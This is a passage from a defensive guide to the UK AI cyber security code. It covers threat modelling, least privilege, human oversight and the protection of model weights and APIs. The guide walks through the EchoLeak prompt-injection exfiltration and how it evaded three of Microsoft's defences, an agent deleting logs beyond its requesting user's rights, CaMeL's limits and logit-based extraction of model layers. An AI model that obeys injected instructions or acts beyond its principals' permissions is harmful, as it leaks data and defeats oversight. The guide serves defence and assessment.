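The guide's example for 3.4 is less convincing. In it, an organisation learns that attackers are using emoticons to get past safety measures and builds a filter to block them. The filter may help for a while, but David C warns against relying on lists of known bad content, because attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. The filter therefore shouldn't lower the likelihood score by much.

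### Passing on unresolved threats

When Developers can't resolve a threat, provision 3.2 requires them to tell System Operators, so they can include it in their own threat models. System Operators must then tell End-users. DSIT only recommends that these warnings describe the risk in detail, including its possible effects and what to do about it, although a warning without those details is of little use.

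The planning chatbot's model provider might state in its API documentation that the model can follow instructions in documents. The council's developers would tell the team running the service which controls they had added and warn that visible instructions could still get through. The guide suggests that operators who receive such a warning check the PDFs. The officer needs only a short notice beside the summary: "Applicants can hide text that changes this summary. Check the cited pages before you decide."

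Two problems can break this chain. First, a provider with thousands of customers will probably publish a warning rather than contact each one, so the council must assign someone to read the documentation. Second, End-users may include attackers. Officers can safely learn how an injection works, but if the fraud company's customers use the detector directly, a detailed account of what it misses would help a dishonest merchant. The code doesn't address this conflict. The company could give its own investigators the details and tell merchants only what to watch for and whom to contact.

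### How threat models fail

Many threat models are generic. Their writers copy a top-ten list, rate every threat "medium" and add the system's name. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. But using a threat catalogue can lead to the same problems if nobody connects its entries to a diagram of the system. The OWASP AI Exchange describes many cases of organisations protecting themselves against threats that didn't matter to them, such as the theft of training data that wasn't sensitive.

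Failures are harder to notice when a control has no named owner. If the register assigns the hidden-text check to "IT", an update may switch the check off without anyone noticing, and the false-summary risk rises back towards 16 while the register still shows 9. Scores can also become outdated when the council moves to a new model without reassessing them, because the new model may read images by default or follow embedded instructions more readily.

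Project pressure can also influence risk scores. If a risk's score falls from 15 to 12 the week before launch, somebody should be able to name the control or test result that justified the change.

### Evidence for Principle 3

An assessor could start with the most recent change of model and ask for the review that followed it. The threat model's version history should show who did the review, which scores they reconsidered and why. OWASP SAMM's *Threat Assessment*, part of a model for grading software security practice, defines three maturity levels, from best-effort identification of threats to proactive improvement. The code does not require a maturity level, so a small organisation with a simple but specific threat model can still meet 3.1.

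| Provision | Evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | A current diagram with trust boundaries, and a scored list of threats that names the catalogue version | A list that would fit any chatbot |
| 3.1.1 | Change records with a security decision for each, including changes of model | No review since launch |
| 3.1.2 | A list of the model's unused abilities, and a test showing that the system rejects image input | A system prompt as the only restriction |
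| 3.1.3 | A risk tolerance older than the scores, with reasons and costs for the chosen controls | Several scores just below the limit |
| 3.2 | The warnings that developers sent, the operator's updated threat model and the notice that users see | A warning in documentation that nobody at the operator has read |
| 3.4 | A register with named owners, signed acceptances and expiry dates | Every risk marked "resolved" |

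## Designing for attack, limiting permissions and keeping humans in charge

Provision 2.2 requires Developers and System Operators to design and build AI systems that withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. A language model that reads outsiders' text cannot literally meet this requirement, because nobody has found a complete defence against prompt injection. The provision makes more sense as a requirement to limit harm. If an attacker fools the model, the system around it should keep the damage within bounds the organisation chose in advance. The UK government's implementation guide supports this reading by advising organisations to assume some level of compromise and plan for it.

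### What "withstand" can mean

David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker doesn't have, and "inherently" means that developers can't remove the flaw. He therefore recommends relying mainly on deterministic safeguards, ordinary code that blocks an action whatever the model outputs. Developers can also mark outside text as data, or train the model to prioritise its operator's instructions. Both make an attack less likely to succeed, but the outcome still depends on the model.

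The council could turn this into a design statement for its planning chatbot: "Whatever an applicant's PDF contains, the chatbot can't change a record, send a message or reveal another application." This is more useful to engineers than "the chatbot resists prompt injection" because they can build and check it, rather than hope the model behaves as intended. The statement doesn't cover whether the chatbot summarises the PDF accurately, so the council has to deal with that risk separately.

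For the fraud detector, deterministic safeguards might include a cap on how much a card can spend in two days. A thief who keeps every payment below the alarm threshold would still hit the cap. The company also has to decide what happens when a payment arrives with no country code, or when the detector goes offline. If the software treats a missing score as zero, a crash lets every stolen card through. A safer design would approve small payments under simple rules and hold the rest for a person to check.

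### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads an employee's email and files, by sending that employee one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack in *EchoLeak*. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. When they later asked Copilot a question about their work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the email's instructions. Its answer included an image whose web address contained confidential text, and the employee's software sent that text out when it tried to load the image.

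The researchers got past all three of Microsoft's defences against this. A classifier for detecting injections missed the email because the email read like an ordinary request to a colleague. A filter that removed external links didn't recognise the link format the researchers used. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch pages from other domains.

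EchoLeak showed that such an attack can work against a widely used product, though Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. The company fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure.

Copilot couldn't send email, but data could still get out when the user's software displayed its answers. A designer who listed only Copilot's tools might have missed this. A list of permissions therefore has to include whatever the user's software does automatically with the output.

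Reddy and Gujral argue that strictly separating outside email from internal files could have blocked the EchoLeak attack. They suggest, for example, putting tags around external text and telling the model not to follow instructions inside them. This separation is weak because the model may still follow those instructions. Software that never puts an outsider's email and confidential files into the same prompt would have stopped the attack however the attacker worded the email, but Copilot couldn't then answer a question that needs both.

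### Permissions for a system that acts

Provision 2.6 applies when an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources. Developers and System Operators must give it only the permissions it needs to function, and must assess the risk of each. Security teams call this limit on permissions least privilege. It matters more for an agent than for a conventional program because an agent chooses its own actions, and an attacker may influence those choices.

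The UK government's guide suggests listing every proposed integration and its permissions, then asking a security specialist what harm the system could do with them. The specialist should consider every state the model might be in, including ones its designers never intended, which in practice means assuming the model is hostile.

Suppose the council wants its planning chatbot to handle correspondence and arrange site visits as well as summarise PDFs. The review might look like this:

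| Integration | First proposal | What a hostile model could do | Narrower permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case records | Read and edit all cases | Delete objections or alter a decision | Read the open case and add draft notes |
| Planning inbox | Read every message | Collect objectors' addresses and legal advice | Read messages filed under the open case |
| Outgoing email | Write to anyone | Send stolen records to an attacker | Draft a reply; an officer sends it |
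| Calendar | Edit all officers' diaries | Cancel visits across the department | Book free slots for the case officer, up to five a day |
| Web access | Open any page | Hide data in a web address | None |

The specialist also has to consider how integrations combine, because the guide covers what would happen if the system used them in the wrong order or for unintended purposes. Reading the inbox and opening web pages are each fairly safe alone, but together they complete the lethal trifecta.

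Telling an agent in a system prompt to "never email anyone outside the council" doesn't limit its permissions. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC warned organisations not to rely on prompts alone, or on a model's built-in safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates this interim advice to 20 August 2026. In long tasks, an agent may lose an instruction when the software compresses earlier text to make room for more.

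### Whose permissions the agent uses

The council's agent would be quickest to build if it used the officer's own login, but it could then access everything the officer can. The NCSC advises giving each agent its own identity and credentials that expire as soon as practicable. A proxy, a program between the agent and other systems, can add the credentials to the agent's requests so that the agent never receives them.

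Giving an agent a separate identity can create a new problem if the agent has more permissions than the person instructing it. The NCSC and its counterparts in four other countries give an example in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, which it has permission to do but the employee does not.

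Software should therefore check the user's rights as well as the agent's each time the agent acts. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who later compromises one component can then use the old approvals to reach customer accounts.

David C also recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, an idea that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An applicant can't edit the council's records, so the chatbot shouldn't be able to edit them while the applicant's PDF is in its prompt. Together, these rules allow an action only if the task needs it, the user is allowed to do it, and so is everyone whose text the model has read. That would block a lot of useful work, but it gives the council a safe default, and the council can record its reasons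 for each exception.

The August advice also covers sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. Turner reports that the NCSC wants agents to run in one at all times, with network access denied by default where possible. The NCSC grades network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access to no external access with a locally hosted model. The council can't reach the strictest level because it rents its model, but it can block every connection except those to the provider and the few council systems on its list.

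The five countries' agencies go further and say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, a limit the code doesn't set. This limit is a sensible starting point for a council that is new to agents. The council could use an agent to arrange site visits, but not to handle confidential legal advice.

### CaMeL, a design that limits harm

Some tasks require a system to read outsiders' text and then act. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design for such tasks. CaMeL builds on Willison's idea of having one model plan and another read untrusted text.

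Suppose an officer types, "Email the site-visit notes for Mill Lane to the applicant's architect." CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

1. A privileged model reads the officer's request and nothing from outsiders. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: open the application, find the architect's address, fetch the notes, send them.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the application and returns the address.
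3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each piece of data with its source and the people allowed to read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the labels and allows or denies the action.

Suppose the application contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole planning inbox. The quarantined model may follow it, but it has no tools, and the program has no step for forwarding an inbox. A cleverer attacker would hide an instruction to return the attacker's address in place of the architect's. The program would then send the notes as the officer asked, but to the attacker. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that separating the two models may not stop this kind of attack, which is why CaMeL has labels and policies. If the label on the notes lists only planning staff and the architect on the case record, the policy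 blocks the program from sending them to anyone else.

One of the main drawbacks is that someone has to write those policies. A loose policy lets the attack through, but a strict one will block legitimate work, for example when an applicant changes architect and nobody has updated the record. CaMeL also suits tasks that the privileged model can plan without seeing the outside text. That excludes requests like "Do whatever this email asks", which are the kind attackers would like to exploit.

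Researchers have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides injections in the material agents read as they work. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks and completes a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that it is much more secure than three simpler defences: restricting the agent to tools that seem relevant, marking outside text as data, and repeating the user's request after that text. The paper describes the loss of usefulness as "comparatively modest" and likely to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. An organisation would still need to test CaMeL on its own work, since a council's tasks may be harder to plan in advance than the benchmark's.

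Later research has extended the design. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* applies it to systems where several agents pass work to one another. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal way to describe the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it.

CaMeL wouldn't solve the council's original problem. If a hidden instruction makes the quarantined model write a false summary, the interpreter can label the summary as coming from the applicant, but it can't detect that the summary is false. The remaining defence is the officer who reads it. The council would gain little from using CaMeL with a chatbot that only summarises, because such a chatbot has no tools to misuse.

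### Approval before an action, override after it

Principle 4 covers human responsibility. DSIT recommends that organisations build in and maintain ways for people to oversee an AI system (4.1), but doesn't specify when a person should step in.

The UK government's guide uses two features of a chatbot to show how human oversight can depend on risk. When the chatbot schedules appointments or orders office supplies, it acts immediately and staff can cancel afterwards, because a mistake does low to moderate harm. When it offers customers personalised packages, a member of staff must approve each offer first, because a bad one carries high legal and reputational risks.

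An override works only if somebody notices the mistake in time to undo it, so timing and reversibility matter as well as the size of the harm. If the council's agent books a site visit on Monday for Thursday, the officer has three days to spot an error. If it emails confidential advice to an applicant, nobody can take that back. The council should therefore rely on overrides for bookings and require approval for emails, even though most emails are harmless. The limit of five bookings a day also helps, because an officer can cancel five bad bookings more easily than 500.

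The NCSC calls these arrangements "human in the loop", where people approve actions before the agent takes them, and "human on the loop", where people watch and can intervene. Human-on-the-loop oversight becomes weaker as agents get faster. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* notes that problems are harder to spot when an agent acts faster than people can review.

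The agent must not decide for itself which actions need approval, because an attacker who controls the model could then have it classify a dangerous action as routine. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners leave that decision to designers or operators. The council can enforce this by putting the approval step in the email software, so that no message goes out without an officer's confirmation.

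People also need a way to stop the agent altogether. As Turner reports, the NCSC warns that ending the agent's own process may not be enough. Operators should be able to cut its network access and its connection to the model as well.

### When human review counts as a control

If an organisation relies on human oversight to control a risk, provision 4.3 requires its Developers or System Operators to design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures that make the oversight work. The council's risk register gives false summaries a lower score partly because officers check the decisive points, so the provision applies. A staff handbook instruction to be careful wouldn't satisfy it, because that isn't a technical measure.

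The council might show each important claim beside the page it came from, and stop officers from recording a decision until they have opened those pages. Officers can open a page without reading it, so the council also has to check that they catch errors.

Human reviewers may not notice a compromised agent. In Li and colleagues' experiment, three-quarters of participants missed it even with the strongest warning. Those participants were doing a task, and an officer with specific claims to check might do better. But if each reviewer missed three attacks in four, adding a second, independent reviewer would still leave 56% of attacks undetected. The real figure would probably be higher, because both reviewers would be reading the same convincing summary.

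*Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, is more optimistic about people. It cites an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which identified human review and good security practice as critical to limiting the damage in a test case. This is plausible, because a person can recognise a problem that no designer anticipated. The article also says that human vigilance matters more than technical barriers when agents are more capable, which is hard to reconcile with the experiment. Vigilance is useful as an extra layer, but an organisation shouldn't rely on it where code could block the action.

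The UK government's guide recommends measuring how accurate reviewers' decisions are. The approval rate is easy to collect but is a poor measure of accuracy. If an agent makes 50 requests a week and one is wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them and a reviewer who never reads them approves 100%.

Planting errors works better. The council could put dummy applications with false summaries into officers' normal work and count how many they catch. It would need a fair number of them, because if officers catch 15 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from about 53% to 89%. With 75 out of 100, the range narrows to about 66% to 82%. A small council could collect these results over a year and reconsider the score in its risk register if officers do badly.

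In its hiring chatbot example, the guide suggests reviewing a sample of the candidates flagged as unsuitable. This would reveal people the system had wrongly rejected but miss anyone who got approved by hiding an instruction in their CV, so the sample should include successful candidates too. Likewise, the fraud company's investigators should check some of the payments that the detector passed, because a successful evasion attack never appears among the flagged ones.

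Reviewers also need time. An officer who gets 200 requests a day and spends one minute on each will spend more than three hours on them, and will soon start to skim. Requiring approval only where a mistake would be serious or irreversible makes officers more likely to read what they approve.

### Outputs that people can check

DSIT recommends designing systems so that people can easily assess the outputs they are responsible for. Making those outputs explainable is one way to do this (4.2). For the fraud detector, the guide suggests SHAP or LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to a score. An investigator who sees that an unusual amount made a payment look legitimate might uncover data poisoning.

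Explanations from a language model are less reliable. For a chatbot that makes triage decisions, the guide suggests giving reviewers a summary of the chatbot's reasoning. But an attacker's text that influences the decision can also influence the summary. The EchoLeak email included instructions for Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen no sign that an outsider had affected the answer.

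Where possible, ordinary software should produce the evidence that a reviewer sees. Before an officer approves an email, the screen should show the actual recipient, text and attachments, taken from the outgoing message. It can also show the chatbot's description of the message, but the officer shouldn't have to trust it. For legal answers, the guide suggests citing the principles or past cases behind them. This helps only if the reviewer can open the source, because a model can invent a citation.

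The guide also warns against interfaces that condition people to click "approve". The council could ask officers to select the page that supports a decisive claim, which takes a few seconds longer but is harder to do without looking.

### The Data Custodian's controls and prohibited uses

Data Custodians often depend on engineers to build the controls they ask for. Provision 4.4 recommends that Developers verify that those controls are in the system. Suppose the council's custodian has asked that applicants' phone numbers not be sent to the model provider. A developer can submit a dummy application with an invented number and search the outgoing request for that number. If the custodian has set a retention period, the developer can check that a test record and any copies are gone when the period ends.

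The fraud company has a harder job, because its custodian wants anonymised training data. Removing names may not be enough, since a pattern of shops, dates and amounts can identify someone. The developers should confirm that the name column is empty and also try to match some records to known cardholders.

Provision 4.5 recommends telling End-users which uses are prohibited. The UK government's guide has a separate example for each kind of system:

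- The chatbot tells users at the start of each conversation not to upload classified internal documents.
- The fraud company bans the use of its detector to monitor someone's spending habits without consent.
- The commercial model provider lists prohibited uses in its API terms.
- The small open-access team's licence forbids misinformation campaigns and phishing.

A notice mainly helps honest users who might not realise something is risky. It won't deter an investigator who wants to look up a former partner's spending. The guide therefore also recommends monitoring for prohibited uses and blocking them. The fraud company could let investigators open a cardholder's history only from an active case, and alert a manager to unusual searches. The small team has fewer options after release. The guide suggests safety training and watermarks (hidden marks in the model's output), but someone with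 their own copy of the model can get round both.

### Evidence for resilience and oversight

An assessor can check permissions by having the organisation replace the model with a tester, who issues tool requests by hand, such as a request to email a case file to an unknown address. This test doesn't require a clever prompt injection. The safeguard doesn't depend on the model if the surrounding software blocks the request. If the software sends the file, a better system prompt won't fix the design.

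| Provision | Evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | A statement of what an attacker can't achieve even after fooling the model, the code that enforces it, and a tested fallback for system failure | A filter or system prompt as the only defence |
| 2.6 | A list of integrations with the permissions, worst-case harm and reason for each, matching the live settings | An agent that uses an employee's login or a shared administrator account |
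| 4.1 | A rule for which actions need approval, and a timed test of the stop control | The model decides when to ask |
| 4.2 | A review screen that shows original sources and the exact action awaiting approval | A summary by the model as the only explanation |
| 4.3 | Results from planted errors, with the changes that followed | A high approval rate offered as proof of careful review |
| 4.4 | A test result for each control that the Data Custodian specified | A signed form with no tests |
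| 4.5 | A notice that users see while working, and records of blocked or investigated misuse | A ban that appears only in the terms and conditions |

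## Keeping an inventory and protecting data, weights and interfaces

Limiting what a chatbot can do won't help much if an outsider can rewrite its system prompt or replace the documents it relies on. Provision 5.1 therefore requires Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians to keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets, including how those assets depend on each other. An ordinary inventory of programs, libraries and servers would include the council's web server and text extractor. It could easily miss the system prompt, which may be a few paragraphs on a settings page, and the rented model, which isn't on the council's computers.

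### What goes in the inventory

Suppose the council wants its planning chatbot to cite the relevant local policy in each summary. Its developers split the policy documents into passages and use a second model to turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. They keep the passages and embeddings in a retrieval store, which the chatbot searches for policies relevant to an application. The AI part of the inventory might look like this:

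| Asset | Version and location | Owner | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented language model | Dated version, provider's API | Service manager | Provider's contract and API key |
| System prompt | Version 14, code repository | Lead developer | Written for this version of the model |
| Policy documents | 212 files, planning library | Policy team | None |
| Embedding model | Dated version, provider's API | Lead developer | Same provider and API key |
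| Retrieval store | Built 3 November, council's cloud | Data engineer | Policy documents, embedding model |
| Test suite | 150 dummy applications, 40 with hidden instructions | Security lead | Expected answers based on current policies |
| Summaries and chat logs | Kept for 90 days, council's cloud | Data Custodian | Applicants' PDFs |
| API key | Secrets manager, replaced monthly | IT operations | Provider's account |

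Software inventories lack the last column more often than any other. If the provider retires the embedding model, the council must rebuild the retrieval store, because embeddings from different models aren't comparable. If the policy team withdraws a policy, someone must remove it from the store, or the chatbot will keep citing it.

The fraud-detection company trains its own model, so it also needs entries for its labelled datasets, its model weights and its checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. If a month of payment data is found to be poisoned, the company can use the links between these entries to find which detectors were trained on it. The UK government's implementation guide recommends a register of each model's version, source, training data and retraining, with an optional machine-readable bill of materials.

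Inventories usually become inaccurate because people make copies that they don't record. For example, a data scientist might export payment data to a laptop to try out an idea, then forget about the copy. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, lists less secure copies of sensitive data among 38 ways to steal a model's weights. An organisation should therefore scan its storage for files missing from the inventory instead of relying on staff to register them.

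### Controlling versions and access

Provision 5.2 requires organisations to track, authenticate, version and secure these assets. The guide suggests keeping the chatbot's conversation flows and datasets in Git, a tool that records every change to a set of files, and trained models in a model registry. The council should also record which versions it tested together. If a new prompt and a new model go live on the same day and the summaries get worse, restoring only the old prompt would pair it with a model it was never tested with.

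Under the guide, staff may change prompts, datasets and embeddings only through an automated pipeline, which tests each change before releasing it. For the fraud detector, the guide recommends an alert whenever someone updates a model or dataset outside the pipeline. The pipeline then becomes a target, because anyone who can edit its code can change everything it releases. A second person should approve edits to that code.

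Under provision 6.1, Developers and System Operators must evaluate their access controls and find suitable ways to protect APIs, models, data and pipelines. At the fraud company, data scientists would have access to the training data and machine learning engineers could tune the model. Separating read access from write access also helps. Every planning officer can safely read the council's policies, but very few should be able to add a document to the retrieval store, because a planted policy could affect every summary that cites it, while a malicious PDF affects one planning application.

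Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had an access failure in 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider alerted Anthropic, which then contained the problem within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or customer data. A key restricted to the models the contractors needed would have limited the misuse, and an alert on unusual use might have revealed it sooner.

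Provision 5.4 requires organisations to protect sensitive data from unauthorised access, and the guide recommends encrypting it in storage and in transit. Encryption protects the data if someone steals a disk or intercepts a connection, but not if someone logs in with a valid account, so the guide also recommends alerts for unusual access and large downloads.

Provision 5.4 also contains the only "shall" requirement for End-users, although DSIT doesn't list them among the groups to which Principle 5 primarily applies. A consumer who has never heard of the code can hardly have adopted it. End-users rarely see training or test data, the provision's two examples, and are more likely to leak data by pasting an applicant's file into a public chatbot or sharing a password. The council can make the duty a staff rule and block uploads to unapproved services, but it can't transfer responsibility to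 its officers.

### Cleaning data and inputs

Provision 5.4.1 requires an organisation to check and sanitise the data and inputs it has access to. The council can't inspect a rented model's training data, but it can check the PDFs it receives and the policies in its retrieval store. It can reject unexpected file types, remove text that isn't visible on the page and limit file sizes, though these measures won't stop instructions written in ordinary visible English.

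The fraud company also has to clean its training data. It is easy to reject impossible dates and duplicate payments, but poisoned records, such as the gang's undisputed payments of one odd amount, are harder to find because each is a genuine payment. The company could compare each month's data with the previous month's and look for a sudden cluster of similar payments from new accounts. It could also cap the number of training examples from each account. If 30 accounts each made 20 of these payments, a cap of five would cut the poisoned examples from 600 to 150.

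The company should set suspicious records aside for an investigator rather than delete everything unusual, because fraud is itself unusual. It should also keep a list of what it removed. It must repeat the checks whenever it revises the model in response to user feedback or continuous learning, so if it retrains the model monthly, it must also run the checks monthly.

### Where training data may go

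Provision 6.3 requires Developers to create dedicated environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls to keep them separate. A written policy isn't enough because even specialists make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes building controls to prevent the company's own employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards.

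The provision also limits non-public training data to the training and development environments. The UK government's guide repeats this rule and recommends that the fraud company use anonymised or synthetic (artificially generated) transactions in development. This is compatible with the code, which allows real data in development, because the guide only suggests keeping it out where possible.

The difficulty is that "development" covers two kinds of work. An engineer who is fixing the code that loads payments needs records in the right format, and invented ones will do. The detector itself has to learn from real fraud, because synthetic payments may contain only the tricks that somebody already knew about. The company could therefore use three environments:

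1. Development, where engineers write and test code with synthetic payments.
2. Training, where a few people and an approved pipeline can use real payments, with no general internet access.
3. Production, which receives the finished model but not the training set.

Synthetic data also needs checking. If the company generates it with a model trained on real payments, some of the output may closely match a real customer's records.

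Read literally, provision 6.3 causes a problem for any company that trains models on its own operational data. A payment company's production database holds live payments that later become training data, and DSIT almost certainly didn't mean to ban the company from storing them there. The rule makes sense if it applies to the labelled training set that the company assembles from those records. It doesn't cover the council's retrieval store, which the chatbot needs in production and which isn't training data, but provision 5.4 still protects any sensitive documents there.

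### Proportionate protection for weights

Where training data or weights could be confidential, provision 5.4.2 requires Developers to protect them proportionately. The guide doesn't explain "proportionately" and simply refers readers to its measures for 5.4. RAND offers a more useful scale, based on interviews with 32 experts. It defines five security levels by the attackers that a system could probably stop, and each level includes the controls from those below it. The first four are:

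| Level | Attackers | Examples of added measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs, basic encryption |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys, monitoring of copies |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage, approval by more than one person, software that lets staff use weights without copying them |
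| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |

Level 5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND wrote the scale for the most advanced models and doesn't present it as a compliance standard, but Developers of other models can use it to decide which attackers they need to stop.

The council has no weights to protect. Criminals may want a copy of the fraud company's detector so they can practise evading it, so the company might aim for level 2 and add a level 3 measure such as approval by two people. The commercial model provider should probably aim for at least level 3. The small open-access team gives its weights away, and RAND sees no value in securing individual copies of a public model. But the team still has to protect the master copy from tampering, since every user downloads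 it.

In its *Risk Report: February 2026*, Anthropic listed ten controls for the weights of its more capable models. A second employee must approve access. Only approved devices can log in, staff need hardware keys, and privileged cloud sessions expire after an hour. Stolen credentials don't work from outside approved networks. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments. With a limit of 10 megabits a second, for example, copying out a one-terabyte model would take more than nine days, which would give the security team time to notice.

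That last control wouldn't help the fraud company, because a detector built from decision trees might take up only five megabytes, which could be sent through the same connection in four seconds. Developers of small models have to concentrate on controlling who can read the file. They could also plant fake model weights that trigger an alert when someone opens them, which was among the plans Anthropic published in October 2024 on the page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023).

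Anthropic's programme is meant to stop most attackers that aren't backed by states. It doesn't cover sophisticated insiders, whom the company defines as people who have continuing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. RAND's level 3 includes insiders, so Anthropic's stated aim falls short of that level even though their controls overlap. Anthropic broadened the exclusion in May 2025. Before then, it excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state.

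A published list also can't show that the controls work. The article *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, including those at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but probably couldn't. Outsiders can do little to settle such a dispute. The list may also be out of date, because the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a second edition of the risk report.

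Provision 5.4.2 doesn't mention the methods used to train a model, which can also be valuable. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that, unlike weights, this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can leak some of it.

### What an API can reveal

If a model's answers reveal enough about it, an attacker can copy it without stealing its file. Provision 6.2 requires Developers who offer an external API to apply controls against attacks through it, such as limits on the rate of access.

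Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, extracted exact information from commercial models this way. At each step, a language model produces a list of *h* internal numbers and multiplies it by a matrix, *W*, to get a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*. If an attacker puts the scores from many prompts into a matrix *Q*, then

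*Q* = *W* × *H*,

where *H* contains the internal numbers for each prompt. However many prompts the attacker adds, *Q* can have no more than *h* independent columns. The point at which new prompts stop adding independent columns therefore reveals *h*, the model's width. Factorising *Q* then gives *W* itself, apart from an unknown *h* × *h* transformation.

The APIs returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but they let users raise or lower any token's score. The researchers could work out the original scores by raising tokens into that top group a few at a time.

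With OpenAI's permission, the researchers extracted this final layer from two older models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12. Finding the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 cost $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the whole layer from these would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but didn't do it. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the paper proposes is to stop users from adjusting scores and viewing probabilities in the same request, because doing both makes the attack ten times cheaper.

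The attack recovers only one layer, and the researchers saw no obvious way to reach the others. Distillation is now a bigger concern for a company that sells access to a model. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on the original model's ordinary answers, so hiding the scores doesn't prevent it.

### Why limits per account fail

The UK government's guide suggests that a commercial provider allow "X requests per minute per user" but does not give a value for X. With a limit of 60, one account would need about 11.6 days to make a million queries (1,000,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 16,667 minutes). Twenty accounts together would need about 14 hours.

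Real campaigns use far more accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

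In a later and larger campaign, operators affiliated with Alibaba made over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Each account averaged fewer than 860 a day, or about one every 100 seconds, so a limit of 60 a minute would hardly have affected them.

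A provider therefore has to look for connections between accounts. Anthropic found identical request patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing in DeepSeek's traffic. It now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, because banning them individually achieves little. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Anthropic also makes some users verify their identity, and its models summarise their reasoning so that copied answers are less useful for training. However, comparing requests across accounts involves pooling users' queries, and Carlini and colleagues point out that this creates privacy risks.

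The fraud company needs a different kind of limit, because a few thousand test payments may be enough to copy its detector. At 60 a minute, one merchant could submit 10,000 in under three hours. A daily cap based on each merchant's normal sales would slow this considerably. The company could also look for systematic tests, such as the same card at the same shop with the amount rising by £10 each time. Checking that each merchant account belongs to a real business should make it difficult to open 20 of them.

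The council doesn't sell an API, but anyone can upload a PDF to its website, and the guide recommends limits on web endpoints as well as APIs. These limits stop outsiders from using the council's service to attack the provider's model. The open-access team can't limit queries to copies of its model that run on other people's computers, so the guide marks this measure as not applicable.

### Evidence for assets and interfaces

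An assessor could pick a recent output, such as a summary, and ask which model, prompt and retrieval store produced it and who could have changed each of them. To test the API, the assessor could, with the organisation's agreement, open several accounts, send similar queries from all of them while keeping each below its usage limit, and see whether anyone notices.

| Provision | Evidence | Warning sign |
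|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | An inventory with owners and dependencies, and a recent scan for unregistered copies | A list of software with "AI model" as one entry |
| 5.2 | A record of versions tested together, and an alert from a test change made outside the pipeline | Staff can edit the live system prompt directly |
| 5.4 | Access logs, encryption settings and a rule that tells End-users where they may put data | Encryption offered as the only control |
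| 5.4.1 | Results of checks for each retraining, with the records set aside and the reasons | One clean-up before the first release |
| 5.4.2 | A statement of which attackers the protection should stop, with controls to match | The same controls for every model, whatever its size or value |
| 6.1 | A review of people's and pipelines' permissions, with the access it removed | Former contractors' keys still work |
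| 6.2 | Limits based on normal use, and results of a test with several linked accounts | A limit per account and nothing else |
| 6.3 | A failed attempt to copy training data into production | Separate environments that share one administrator password |

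## Vetting suppliers, models and components

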